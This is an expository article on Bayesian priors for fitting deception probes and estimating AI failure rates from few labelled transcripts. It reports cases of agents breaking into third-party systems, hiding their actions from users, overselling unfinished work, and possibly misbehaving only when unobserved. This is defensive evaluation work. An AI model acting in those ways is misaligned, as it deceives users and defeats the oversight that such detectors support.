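# Weakly informative priors for estimating probes, reward models and failure rates from few labelled examples in AI safety evaluations

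## What a weakly informative prior is, and why few labels call for one

A weakly informative prior is a probability distribution that keeps a statistical estimate within a plausible range but lets it otherwise depend on the data. Statisticians developed the idea mainly between 2006 and 2020, for regressions with too little data. AI safety evaluators now face much the same problem. For example, an evaluator might read 200 transcripts of an AI agent at work and confirm dishonest behaviour in six. The evaluator must then use those six cases to build a detector that flags others and to estimate how often the agent behaves this way.

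The detector will probably be a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that the evaluator trains on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. The figure is a failure rate, and it needs an interval with good coverage, meaning that over repeated samples the interval would contain the true rate about as often as the evaluator claims. An evaluator who also wants to grade responses needs a reward model, which gives each response a score. Developers fit reward models to records of which response people preferred. Six labelled examples are very few for estimating any of these.

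### Why labels are scarce

Serious misbehaviour is rare, at least so far. Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real third-party systems. OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions; according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, none triggered the highest severity level and about 1,000 triggered a moderate alert. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR gathered these cases from its own tests, public documents and company reports, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.

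Milder faults are more common, but their frequency depends heavily on the source of the data. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling of success, such as declaring unfinished work done, in 1.8% of 4,788 public coding sessions (about 86 cases) and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at the research organisation Transluce (about four cases).

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) plan for one to three verified cases. They say there might be so few because training worked, or because the model is deceptive and misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. They want to prepare for the second possibility.

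Even when cases exist, someone has to confirm them. Deciding whether an agent concealed an error can mean checking a long transcript against its tool logs, and deciding whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous takes a specialist. Test sets that specialists write by hand are also small, because each scenario takes up their time. With 50 scenarios and a true failure rate of 2%, the evaluator should expect one failure and has a 36% chance of seeing none.

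One way to address the shortage of labelled examples is to generate more. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception in tool-using agents, supplements its few real cases of concealment and equivocation with dialogues that another language model wrote from 12 scenario templates. More data does help. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for deception were still improving when the training set grew from 39,000 rows to about 153,000. A prior can't make up for a gap of that size, or for a badly chosen training set. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instruction used to build the training data accounted for 70.6% of the variance in their probes' performance. A prior's more modest use is to stop a small sample from producing an absurd estimate.

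### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The failure rate is the simplest case. Statisticians usually work with the log-odds of a rate p, log(p/(1−p)), because logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds effects on that scale. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 3% about −3.5, and 97% about +3.5.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data at each possible value of the rate. For six dishonest transcripts in 200, it is proportional to p⁶(1−p)¹⁹⁴, which peaks at 3%, so 3% is the maximum likelihood estimate. The prior is a distribution over possible values of the rate before seeing the data. Suppose the evaluator chooses a normal prior on the log-odds with centre 0 and standard deviation 2.5, which puts 95% of its probability on rates between 0.7% and 99.3%. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over values after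 seeing the data. Its peak, the posterior mode, is at 3.3%. (Modes here are found on the log-odds scale and converted back to rates.) This small move from 3.0% towards the prior's centre is called shrinkage.

With 200 transcripts, the prior barely matters. If the evaluator also has a specialised test of 20 transcripts and finds no dishonesty in any, maximum likelihood gives a rate of exactly zero, or log-odds of minus infinity. Twenty transcripts are too few to justify that estimate, and the same prior gives a rate of 2.8% instead.

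One can see what a prior implies by drawing rates from it and simulating data from each draw. The simulated data form the prior predictive distribution. With the prior above, the agent is dishonest in more than nine transcripts out of ten in 19% of draws. The evaluator knows that this is far-fetched, so the prior is deliberately made less informative than the evaluator's own knowledge.

### An L2 penalty is a normal prior

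Many people who train probes would say that they use no prior. They do, however, add an L2 penalty, a charge on the sum of the squared coefficients, and the two amount to the same thing. Write β₁, …, β_J for the coefficients of a logistic regression and ℓ(β) for the log of the likelihood. Give each coefficient an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The density of that prior at βⱼ is proportional to exp(−βⱼ²/2σ²). The posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior, so its logarithm is

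log posterior = ℓ(β) − (1/2σ²) Σ βⱼ² + constant.

L2-penalised logistic regression maximises this expression, with a penalty weight of 1/(2σ²), so its estimate is the posterior mode. The penalty weight increases as the prior narrows and is zero when the prior is flat.

In scikit-learn, which most people use for such probes, C multiplies the log-likelihood term and the penalty is half the sum of the squared coefficients, so C equals the prior variance σ². Tyagi and Heimersheim fit their linear probes with C = 1.0, which is equivalent to placing a normal prior with standard deviation 1 on every coefficient, although their likelihood is a weighted one because they weighted the two classes equally. *AgentDecept* also uses L2-regularised logistic regression, after standardising the activations. Standardising matters because the strength of a prior with standard deviation 1 depends on the units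 of the input.

With plenty of labels, people usually choose C by trying several values and keeping whichever does best on held-out data. Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set for their main results, reasoning that someone with only a handful of positive examples cannot spare any. The strength of the penalty then has to come from a software default or from knowledge about plausible coefficients. A weakly informative prior deliberately uses that knowledge to set the penalty.

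The equivalence holds only for the posterior mode. A penalised fit returns one set of coefficients, while the full posterior also gives the uncertainty around them, which is large with six cases.

### Separation

Without a penalty, fitting a probe to a few examples usually fails because of separation, which means that some combination of the inputs classifies every training example perfectly. Suppose there are two examples, an honest one with input −1 and a dishonest one with input +1, and a single coefficient β multiplies the input. The likelihood is 0.53 at β = 1, 0.987 at β = 5 and 0.9999 at β = 10. It keeps rising towards 1 as β grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. A normal prior with standard deviation 1 gives a finite estimate, with the posterior mode at β = 0.67, where the probe gives the dishonest example a 66% chance of being dishonest. Changing only the prior's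 standard deviation, to 2.5, moves the mode to 1.79 and the chance to 86%.

Software also reports a finite estimate under separation, but not a useful one. Gelman (2010), in *Creating structured and flexible models*, shows regressions of American survey respondents' votes on sex, race and income. The coefficient for Black respondents is −1.03 in 1960, −3.64 in 1968 and −2.63 in 1972. For 1964, a year with separation, the software printed −16.83 with a standard error of 420.40.

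Separation is a frequent problem in political surveys, and it is normal for linear probes. If a space has at least as many dimensions as there are examples, some plane will split the examples perfectly whatever their labels, barring exact coincidences. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained honesty probes on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, and their training sets had 340 honest examples plus the dishonest ones. Infinitely many directions separate such a set, and the likelihood approaches the same upper limit along all of them. The penalty therefore determines which direction the probe ends up with, as well as keeping the coefficients small.

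Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference of their scores. An item that wins every comparison therefore gets an infinite score.

Nearly separated data also cause problems. In an experiment from Gelman's slides, 20 animals were split evenly across four doses of a toxin, and 0, 1, 3 and 5 of the five animals at each dose died. Maximum likelihood estimates the slope of the dose effect at 7.8 ± 4.9, while a weakly informative prior reduces the estimate to 4.4 ± 1.9. The prior cuts the stated uncertainty by more than half, but this is an improvement only if the range the prior was based on is sound.

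### Flat, reference, weakly informative and fully informative priors

A flat prior gives every parameter value equal density, so its posterior mode is the maximum likelihood estimate. A flat prior therefore fails under separation, as Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) point out in *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*.

Reference priors are chosen by a formal rule to add as little information as possible. The best known is the Jeffreys prior, which follows from the likelihood alone and stays consistent when the parameter's scale changes. For a single rate, it has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to the data, imaginary data that statisticians call pseudo-observations. The Jeffreys prior gives usable estimates in separated regressions, but Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues object that it is hard to read as a statement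 about plausible coefficients and holds too little information. Their default, a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, is based on such a statement.

At the other end, a fully informative prior represents everything relevant that the analyst knows. Weakly informative priors lie in between. Gelman (2006, *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*) describes them as proper distributions (ones whose total probability is 1) holding information "intentionally weaker than whatever actual prior knowledge is available". Gelman and Jakulin (2007, *Weakly informative priors*) give their purpose as regularisation and stabilisation. Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014, *Penalising model component complexity*) give the example of someone estimating an adult's height and weight, who can rule out five metres and two kilograms without knowing anything else about the person.

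A wider prior on the log-odds scale is not always more cautious, as the evaluator's two data sets show.

| Prior on the log-odds | Prior probability of a rate below 1% or above 99% | Estimate from 0 in 20 | Estimate from 6 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | under 0.001% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| Normal, standard deviation 2.5 | 7% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Jeffreys | 13% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
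| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 65% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 96% | 0.005% | 3.0% |
| Flat | undefined | 0% | 3.0% |

A prior with a standard deviation of 100 implies near-certainty that the agent is dishonest either almost never or almost always, even though it looks uninformative. The documentation of Stan, a language for fitting Bayesian models, also warns that very diffuse priors pull estimates towards extreme values, just as flat ones do. The narrowest prior has the opposite fault. It is centred on 50% and pulls estimates towards that value, so the estimated failure rate is one in ten even when none of 20 transcripts contains a failure.

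The choice of prior also matters more in the 20-transcript column than in the 200-transcript column. With 200 transcripts, every prior from the second row down gives about 3%, while with 20 the estimates range from 2.8% to zero. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can often only be understood in the context*, make the general point that a prior often cannot be judged apart from the likelihood it will be combined with.

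### A formal definition

Gelman's wording does not include a way to check that a prior is weaker than the available knowledge. Evans and Jang (2011) supply a test in *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another*. The test is based on prior-data conflict, which occurs when the observed data are very surprising under the prior.

The analyst begins with a base prior, the one that best reflects current information, and a candidate to replace it. For any data set, a prior's conflict score is the probability, under its predictive distribution, of data at least as improbable as those observed. A score below some cutoff, say 0.05, counts as a conflict. The analyst then calculates how often each prior would conflict with data generated from the base prior. The candidate is weakly informative relative to the base prior at that cutoff if it conflicts no more often than the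 base prior does, and uniformly so if this holds at every cutoff. One minus the ratio of the candidate's conflict rate to the base prior's measures how much less informative the candidate is.

For the mean of normal data, if two normal priors share a centre, the candidate qualifies as weakly informative relative to the base prior exactly when it is wider. With plenty of data, a standard deviation only 14% greater than the base prior's halves the conflicts at the 0.05 cutoff.

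For a rate with a base prior concentrated around 50% (a Beta(6, 6) distribution), Evans and Jang find that a uniform prior is weakly informative but the Jeffreys prior is not. The Jeffreys prior concentrates its probability near 0 and 1, so the middling results that the base prior predicts are unlikely under it. In logistic regression, which they test on the design of the 20-animal experiment, a prior on a coefficient stops being weakly informative if it is made too wide. As the prior on the constant term widens, the predictions concentrate on two outcomes, either every animal dies or none does, as in the lower rows of the table above.

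The definition is relative to a base prior, which someone still has to state. Many candidate priors will usually satisfy it, and Evans and Jang give no criterion for choosing among them.

### What researchers do in practice

Practitioners disagree about what counts as a weakly informative prior. For *Prior Setting in Practice* (2020), Sarma and Kay surveyed 50 researchers and interviewed nine of them. All 50 considered the same experiment, in which people adopt one of two postures and then pump a virtual balloon up to 128 times. The researchers chose priors for the average number of pumps and for the difference between postures.

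Sarma and Kay classified 22 participants as aiming for a weakly informative prior on the average. Fifteen of them kept the predicted probability of impossible values (above 128 pumps) under 5%, and seven did not. Sarma and Kay classified 26 participants as aiming for a weakly informative prior on the difference between postures, and the scales these participants chose covered the whole range the survey tool allowed, from 0.2 to 1.0 in log units. With a normal distribution, a scale of 0.2 implies that one posture very probably yields no more than 1.5 times as many pumps as the other, while a scale of 1.0 allows for seven times as many.

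Some of this spread is genuine disagreement. The interviews suggest that people's scepticism depended on their past experience, and those who knew about psychology's failed replications tended to prefer narrow priors. The survey also used a convenience sample, recruited largely through the researchers' Twitter followers. It included many users of Stan, among whom weakly informative priors are unusually popular, so if anything we would expect respondents to share an understanding of the term.

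Some of the spread, though, may come from misreading the scale. One interviewee picked a standard deviation of 1 for the difference, reasoning that an effect of 3 or 5 was unlikely, then revised it after seeing the same prior drawn as a ratio between the two postures. Seven of the nine interviewees preferred to set priors on the scale of the outcome. Priors for probe coefficients and failure rates are usually on the log-odds scale, where the same mistake is just as easy.

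## Turning a plausible range into a prior

The log-odds scale is easier to work with if the analyst first decides which outcomes are plausible and then derives the prior from them. Gelman and colleagues developed a way to do this for logistic regression in 2008, and several later proposals were made in response. They put the inputs on a common scale, set a limit on how far one input is likely to move the outcome, and chose a distribution that makes larger movements improbable.

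### Rescaling the inputs

Because the strength of a prior depends on the units of the inputs, the first step is to fix those units.

Gelman and colleagues shift each binary input to a mean of 0 and keep its two values 1 apart. If 10% of transcripts mention a deadline, the input becomes 0.9 for those transcripts and −0.1 for the rest. They shift every other input to a mean of 0 and rescale it to a standard deviation of 0.5, so one unit is two standard deviations. For transcript length, that is roughly the difference between a short transcript and a long one. They use 0.5 because a binary input that splits the data evenly takes the values −0.5 and +0.5, which also gives it a standard deviation of 0.5. This makes coefficients roughly comparable across the two kinds of input.

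Machine-learning software usually rescales inputs to a standard deviation of 1 instead. This halves the coefficients, so the prior's scale must be halved too. Scikit-learn's default of C = 1.0, applied to inputs with a standard deviation of 1, corresponds to a normal prior with standard deviation 2 on the 2008 scale.

The rescaling also makes the prior stricter for interactions, which are products of inputs. Three evenly split binary inputs each take the values ±0.5, so their product is ±0.125. A coefficient of 5 on one input moves the log-odds by 5, while the same coefficient on the product moves them by only 1.25.

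One drawback is that the mean and standard deviation come from the sample, so the prior depends on the data. Gelman and colleagues don't consider this a major concern in practice, though they imagine it could cause difficulties when samples are very small. AI evaluators can often avoid this problem by computing the mean and standard deviation from unlabelled transcripts, since they usually have plenty of them.

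### From a limit of 5 to a Cauchy prior

The method's only prior knowledge is that a typical change in an input is unlikely to move the log-odds by more than 5. A change of 5 takes a probability from about 1% to 50%, or from 50% to about 99%. A change of 10 takes it from about 1% to about 99%, and Gelman and colleagues say they rarely encounter an input that strong. In a safety evaluation, such an input would be a nearly perfect detector on its own.

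To turn the statement into a distribution, they start from the half a success and half a failure that the Jeffreys prior adds when estimating a single rate. Write θ for the log-odds of a rate p. The likelihood of half a success and half a failure is

p^(1/2) (1−p)^(1/2) = e^(θ/2) / (1 + e^θ).

As a function of θ, this is a bell-shaped curve centred on 0, very close to a Student-t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5. Student-t distributions look like normal distributions with heavier tails, and the tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. With infinitely many degrees of freedom the distribution is normal, and with one it is the Cauchy distribution. Gelman and colleagues kept the scale of 2.5 but chose the Cauchy, because they expect most coefficients to be small and a few to be very large.

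The intercept, which sets the log-odds for an average case, gets a much wider prior, a Cauchy with a scale of 10. A scale of 2.5 would imply that an average case probably has between a 1% and a 99% chance of a positive outcome, which is a poor assumption for rare diseases or for an agent that conceals errors once in ten thousand sessions. The wider prior allows for probabilities down to about one in a billion.

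The Cauchy matches the stated limit only loosely. A Cauchy with a scale of 2.5 puts 30% of its probability on coefficients beyond ±5 and 16% on coefficients beyond ±10. A normal distribution with the same scale puts 4.6% beyond ±5 and almost nothing beyond ±10, which is closer to what most people would mean by "unlikely".

### Pseudo-observations in the fitting algorithm

Standard software fits a logistic regression by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems. On each pass it computes the predicted probability pᵢ for every example and replaces the yes-or-no outcome yᵢ with a continuous stand-in,

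zᵢ = ηᵢ + (yᵢ − pᵢ) / (pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)),

where ηᵢ is the example's predicted log-odds. It assigns the stand-in a variance of 1/(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), fits a linear regression that gives more weight to examples with less variance, and repeats until the coefficients settle. Under separation they never settle. The huge coefficient that the software printed for the 1964 election survey reflects only how many passes it made before it gave up.

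Gelman and colleagues add the prior to this procedure as extra rows of data, one for each coefficient. The row for coefficient j has a 1 for input j, a 0 for every other input, an outcome equal to the prior's centre (normally 0) and a variance of σⱼ². Each row works like a noisy direct measurement of its coefficient. Because every coefficient has one, the least-squares problem always has a unique solution, even if the real examples are separated or two inputs are identical.

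With a normal prior, that is all the algorithm needs. A Student-t prior takes one more step, which uses the fact that a Student-t distribution is an average of normal distributions with different variances. The algorithm treats each σⱼ² as unknown and updates it on every pass:

σⱼ² = (βⱼ² + Vⱼ + νs²) / (1 + ν).

Here Vⱼ is the current estimate of the coefficient's variance, s is the scale of the prior and ν is its degrees of freedom. For the Cauchy, ν is 1. If the data move a coefficient's estimate far from zero, σⱼ² grows and the pseudo-observation gets less weight, so the prior shrinks that coefficient less. The output is an approximate posterior mode with a standard error for each coefficient.

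### How well the default performs

In an experiment in which 20 animals each received one of four doses of a toxin, the default Cauchy prior roughly halves the estimated coefficient. With the dose rescaled, the estimate is 10.2 ± 6.4 under maximum likelihood and 5.4 ± 2.2 under the Cauchy prior (7.8 and 4.4 on the original log-dose scale). The two fitted curves are still hard to tell apart with so few animals. At the second-lowest dose, one of the five animals died, and the Cauchy fit predicts a death rate of 27%. The standard error of the observed proportion is about 20 percentage points.

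Gelman and colleagues fitted the same regression to the election surveys for every presidential election from 1952 to 2000, using Cauchy, Student-t and normal priors, all with a scale of 2.5. All three priors gave a reasonable coefficient for 1964, when none of the Black respondents supported the Republican candidate, and left the estimates for other years essentially unchanged. A similar problem arose in a regression from a study of homeless people with HIV. Maximum likelihood put one coefficient at −20.99 with a standard error of 888.74, and the Cauchy prior changed this to −6.74 with a standard error of 1.22. The new estimate is still beyond the limit of 5, which the prior's heavy tails allow.

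The answers in these examples look sensible. To test whether such answers also predict well, Gelman and colleagues used 45 public datasets, ranging from 23 cases to 8,124. They split each dataset into five parts, fitted the model to four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this for each part. Averaged over the datasets, a Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.75 predicted best. Maximum likelihood and the Jeffreys prior had errors too large to fit on their chart. The best prior varied between datasets. For one set of spam emails it was a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.8, and for a set of chess endgames a Student-t with 2 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.8.

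They nevertheless recommended a scale of 2.5. If 0.75 describes the coefficients in typical datasets, 2.5 is deliberately vaguer, as a weakly informative prior should be. They call this choice conservative, meaning that it stays closer to maximum likelihood, the existing convention.

Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) questioned that sense of the word themselves in their talk *Bayesian generalized linear models and an appropriate default prior*. They pointed out that maximum likelihood under separation predicts a probability of exactly zero for some new cases. Such a prediction is hardly cautious, and a logarithmic scoring rule gives it an infinite penalty if one of those cases turns out positive. Gelman (2014) later wrote that the Cauchy prior with a scale of 2.5 "really is too weak in general" and that he had moved towards stronger priors in his own applied work.

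For a detector that people will judge by its predictions, the cross-validation is a reason, though not a strong one, to start with a prior narrower than the 2008 default. The datasets cover mushrooms, credit applications and breast cancer, among other things, but nothing like a language model's activations. The test also scored only the predictions from the posterior mode, so it provides little evidence about whether the accompanying uncertainty is right.

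### A worked example with twelve transcripts

Suppose an evaluator compares the six transcripts flagged as dishonest with six benign ones. The agent edited a test file in all six dishonest transcripts and in none of the benign ones. Code this feature as +0.5 when it is present and −0.5 when it is absent, and leave out the intercept, since the two groups are equal in size. The log-odds of dishonesty are then β/2 with the feature and −β/2 without it. All twelve transcripts contribute the same factor to the likelihood, which is

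L(β) = [1 / (1 + e^(−β/2))]¹².

The feature separates the transcripts, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. With a normal prior of standard deviation σ, the posterior mode is the value at which the pull of the prior balances the pull of the data:

β/σ² = 6 / (1 + e^(β/2)).

With a Cauchy prior of scale s, the left-hand side becomes 2β/(s² + β²).

| Prior on β | Prior probability beyond ±5 | Prior probability beyond ±10 | Posterior mode | Chance of dishonesty, feature present | Same, if 3% of all transcripts are dishonest |
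|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, scale 1 | under 0.0001% | almost 0 | 1.8 | 71% | 7% |
| Normal, scale 2.5 | 4.6% | 0.006% | 4.2 | 89% | 20% |
| Student-t (7 degrees of freedom), scale 2.5 | 8.6% | 0.5% | 4.5 | 91% | 23% |
| Cauchy, scale 0.75 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 5.5 | 94% | 33% |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 30% | 16% | 6.0 | 95% | 38% |
| Flat | undefined | undefined | infinite | 100% | 100% |

Without the feature, the chance of dishonesty is 100% minus the figure in the fifth column, which is 29% under the narrowest prior and 5% under the wider Cauchy.

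The last column matters most in practice. Half of the twelve transcripts are dishonest, but far fewer would be in deployment. If the share in deployment is 3%, the log-odds fall by about 3.5. The evaluator would then estimate that a transcript with an edited test file has either a 7% or a 38% chance of being dishonest, depending only on the prior.

The shape of the tails has a large effect. Cutting the scale of the Cauchy from 2.5 to 0.75 moves the mode only from 6.0 to 5.5, while cutting the scale of the normal from 2.5 to 1 moves it from 4.2 to 1.8. This is because the pull of a normal prior is β/σ², which grows as the coefficient moves away from zero, whereas the pull of a Cauchy is roughly 2/β once β is well above the scale. The Cauchy's pull therefore weakens as β grows and hardly depends on the scale.

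The narrow normal prior fits this example poorly. If the feature had only a 71% chance of classifying each transcript correctly, it would get all twelve right less than 2% of the time. With an 89% chance it would do so about 24% of the time, and with a 95% chance about 56%. But this reasoning holds only if the evaluator chose the feature in advance. Someone who searched through thousands of features should expect at least one to split twelve transcripts perfectly by luck, and would have good grounds for a narrow prior. The same applies to probes on raw activations, because they have thousands of coefficients.

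### When the posterior mean does not exist

Many analysts report the posterior mean instead of the mode, and estimate it by averaging samples from the posterior. This can fail with a Cauchy prior. A Cauchy distribution's tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and the average of its draws does not converge as the number of draws grows. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, worked out when the posterior also has no mean.

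Their answer depends on whether the input is what they call a solitary separator, which separates the two classes by itself with a cut at zero. Examples at zero may belong to either class. They proved that, with independent Cauchy priors, the posterior mean of a coefficient exists if and only if its input is not a solitary separator. The edited-test-file feature is a solitary separator because it is positive in every dishonest transcript and negative in every benign one.

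In that example, the likelihood is nearly 1 for large β, so the posterior density falls off like the Cauchy prior, in proportion to 1/β². The mean is the integral of β times the density. For large β this product is proportional to 1/β, whose integral grows without limit, so the posterior has no mean. A normal prior, or a Student-t prior with more than one degree of freedom, has a mean, and the likelihood never exceeds 1, so the posterior mean always exists.

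Centring an input can determine whether the posterior mean exists. Ghosh and colleagues describe 100 cases, 75 of them positive, with a binary input that is 0 for the first 50 cases and 1 for the last 50. All 25 negative cases are among the first 50. The input is a solitary separator when coded as 0 and 1, but not when coded as −0.5 and +0.5, because the first 50 cases, which include both classes, then fall below zero. The posterior mean therefore exists only under the second coding.

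The Cauchy prior causes practical problems beyond missing means. In the twelve-transcript example, the posterior under a Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 has its mode at 6.0 but puts 54% of its probability on coefficients above 10, which the prior was supposed to make unlikely. Under a normal prior with the same scale, the figure is about 0.1%. An evaluator who looked only at the mode would not notice the difference.

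Ghosh and colleagues found something similar in real data, with 22 binary features from cardiac images and a training set of 80 patients. After centring, all the posterior means existed, but for the two features involved in separation they were 10.0 and 5.6 under Cauchy priors and 2.7 and 1.4 under normal priors. On 187 test patients, the model with Cauchy priors misclassified 27.3% and the model with normal priors 25.1%. These error rates differ by only about four patients, so the main reason to prefer normal priors is that they gave more believable coefficients. In a second dataset, which had no separation, the choice of prior made practically no difference.

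They advise using normal priors by default for a full Bayesian analysis of separated data, or a Student-t with 7 degrees of freedom if robustness is a concern. They still consider the posterior mode under the Cauchy prior fast and workable for someone who needs only point estimates. Safety evaluators with a handful of cases will often have separated data and will want the uncertainty too, so the advice for the full analysis is more relevant to them.

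### Firth's correction

All of these priors need a scale, and someone has to choose it. David Firth proposed an alternative in 1993 that has no scale to choose. It adds a penalty based on the Jeffreys prior to the log-likelihood:

ℓ(β) + ½ log |XᵀW(β)X|.

X is the table of inputs, with one row per example, W(β) is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the bars denote the determinant. Each diagonal entry is largest when pᵢ is 50% and falls to zero as pᵢ approaches 0 or 1. The penalty therefore grows without limit as the coefficients go to infinity.

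Firth originally wanted to remove the largest part of the bias in maximum likelihood estimates, which tend to be too far from zero in logistic regression. Users then noticed that his penalized estimates also stayed finite under separation. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) proves that they are always finite if X has full rank, meaning that no input is a linear combination of the others. It also proves that the penalty pulls the predicted probabilities towards 50%.

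In the twelve-transcript example, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to twelve successes. The estimated chance of dishonesty is 12.5/13, or 96%, and β is 6.4. The penalty shrinks β less than any of the proper priors in the table do.

Firth's method is useful to an evaluator whose findings a developer might dispute, because the analyst doesn't choose a range and so can't be accused of picking a convenient one. The results also don't depend on the units of the inputs, and the major statistics packages include the method.

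There are several objections:

- The penalty depends on the whole set of inputs. Gelman notes that the Jeffreys prior changes every time someone adds a predictor, which makes it hard to see as a general default.
- It pulls the intercept towards 50% along with everything else. Rahman and Sultana (2017), in *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction*, found that this biased the average predicted risk, by even more than maximum likelihood did. The bias is awkward if the outcome is rare misbehaviour.
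- Finite estimates can give false confidence. Kosmidis and Firth point out that for any fixed set of inputs the method can return only finitely many estimates, each with a finite standard error. If a true coefficient is large enough, the usual intervals miss it every time, whatever confidence level they claim.
- The proof needs full rank, which is impossible if there are more inputs than examples. With 8,192 activations and a few hundred transcripts, the determinant is zero and the penalty is undefined.

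The last point may also help explain why the Jeffreys prior did so badly in the 2008 cross-validation, since some of those datasets had more predictors than cases. One had 103 predictors and 32 cases.

### Log-F priors

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and Mohammad Ali Mansournia prefer a prior that readers can check against what they know. Their log-F(m, m) prior on a coefficient has a density proportional to

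e^(mβ/2) / (1 + e^β)^m.

This is the likelihood of m/2 successes and m/2 failures. With m = 1, it is the curve Gelman and colleagues started from before they moved to the Cauchy. Its tails are heavier than a normal distribution's but much lighter than a Cauchy's, and about 10% of its probability lies beyond ±5.

The prior is easy to state as a range of odds ratios, which epidemiologists usually use to report effects. An odds ratio is e^β, the factor by which a one-unit increase in the input multiplies the odds of the outcome. The log-F(1,1) prior puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/648 and 648, and log-F(2,2) puts 95% between 1/39 and 39.

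Greenland, Mansournia and Altman (2016), in *Sparse data bias*, demonstrate the method on 24 children in a study of leukaemia near a nuclear reprocessing plant. Three of the four children with leukaemia had fathers with high radiation exposure, as did one of the 20 children without leukaemia. The odds ratio is (3 × 19)/(1 × 1) = 57. If only two of the children with leukaemia had had highly exposed fathers, it would be 19. They argue that almost everyone would expect the true ratio to lie between 1/40 and 40, since a larger effect would probably have caused a massive outbreak among the exposed.

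To impose that range, the analyst adds two artificial records to the data, one with a positive outcome and one with a negative outcome. Both have a 1 for the input in question and a 0 for every other input, including the constant column for the intercept. Giving each record a weight of 1 produces the log-F(2,2) prior, and a weight of ½ produces log-F(1,1). Greenland and colleagues supply weights for other ranges, such as 1.32 for odds ratios between 1/20 and 20 and 1.95 for odds ratios between 1/10 and 10. Any logistic regression program that accepts weights can then fit the model unmodified.

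| Method | Estimated odds ratio for leukaemia |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 57 |
| Firth | 30.3 |
| Log-F, range 1/648 to 648 | 22.2 |
| Log-F, range 1/39 to 39 | 11.6 |
| Log-F, range 1/4 to 4 | 2.4 |

The 95% interval for the fourth row is 1.46 to 146, compared with 3.90 to 2,392 for maximum likelihood (both by the profile-likelihood method, which they recommend for sparse data). The data remain weak under any of these priors, and a confident enough analyst can shrink the estimated effect almost to nothing, as in the last row.

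For the twelve transcripts, log-F(1,1) gives a coefficient of 4.8 and a 92% chance of dishonesty when the feature is present, and log-F(2,2) gives 3.4 and 84%. These are close to the estimates from the normal and Student-t priors with a scale of 2.5.

Rahman and Sultana compared the methods on simulated data with about as few positive cases as a safety evaluator might have. In their hardest setting, each dataset had 120 records and, on average, between six and seven positive outcomes. The true coefficient of a binary input was 0.9. Firth's method and log-F(1,1) underestimated it by 3% and 4% on average, and log-F(2,2), which shrinks estimates more, by 21%. But log-F(2,2) had a mean squared error of 0.50, compared with about 0.75 for the other two, because its estimates varied less from sample to sample. However, the true coefficient was well inside the range of every prior. If it had been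 much larger, the extra shrinkage could have made log-F(2,2) the worse choice.

The intercept needs separate treatment. Greenland and Mansournia advise giving it no prior, or one centred away from zero, so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. Gelman sees the same problem but is reluctant to omit the prior, because the estimate becomes infinite when a subset of the data contains only successes or only failures. Evaluators will often have subsets with no failures, so a wide prior centred on a plausible failure rate is safer than a flat one.

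### Predicting from the whole posterior

With any prior, the evaluator can make a prediction by plugging the posterior mode into the model, or by computing the predicted probability for every plausible set of coefficients and averaging the results, weighted by posterior probability. This average always exists, even under a Cauchy prior, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

*Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) argues for averaging on decision-theoretic grounds. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the harm of unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of needed treatment. The expected benefit of treating is linear in the risk, so when the risk is uncertain, only its mean matters to the decision. The same argument applies to an evaluator deciding whether a human should read a transcript.

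They tested this on records of 40,830 heart attack patients. They repeatedly drew small samples, fitted models with seven predictors and measured how useful the predictions were for treatment decisions in the remaining patients. With samples of 250 patients, which contained about 17 deaths on average, averaging did better than the plug-in method under all four priors and at all three thresholds. Under the log-F(2,2) prior and a 2% threshold, the plug-in method would have needed about 401 patients to do as well as averaging did with 250. Log-F(2,2) with averaging scored highest at every threshold for that sample size.

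The gain from averaging was greatest under a flat prior, where the plug-in predictions were most extreme, and it shrank as the samples grew. It can be small even with very little data. For the twelve transcripts and a normal prior with a scale of 2.5, averaging lowers the predicted chance of dishonesty only from 89% to 88%. Switching from one prior to another changes the prediction far more.

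## Fitting a probe from a handful of labelled examples

A linear probe on raw activations has a coefficient for every activation it reads, while a feature such as "the agent edited a test file" has only one. *Telling FIBS* probes open-weight models with between 2,048 and 8,192 activations per token at each layer. Qwen3.5-397B has 4,096, so an evaluator would have to fit that many coefficients to, say, 20 labelled transcripts.

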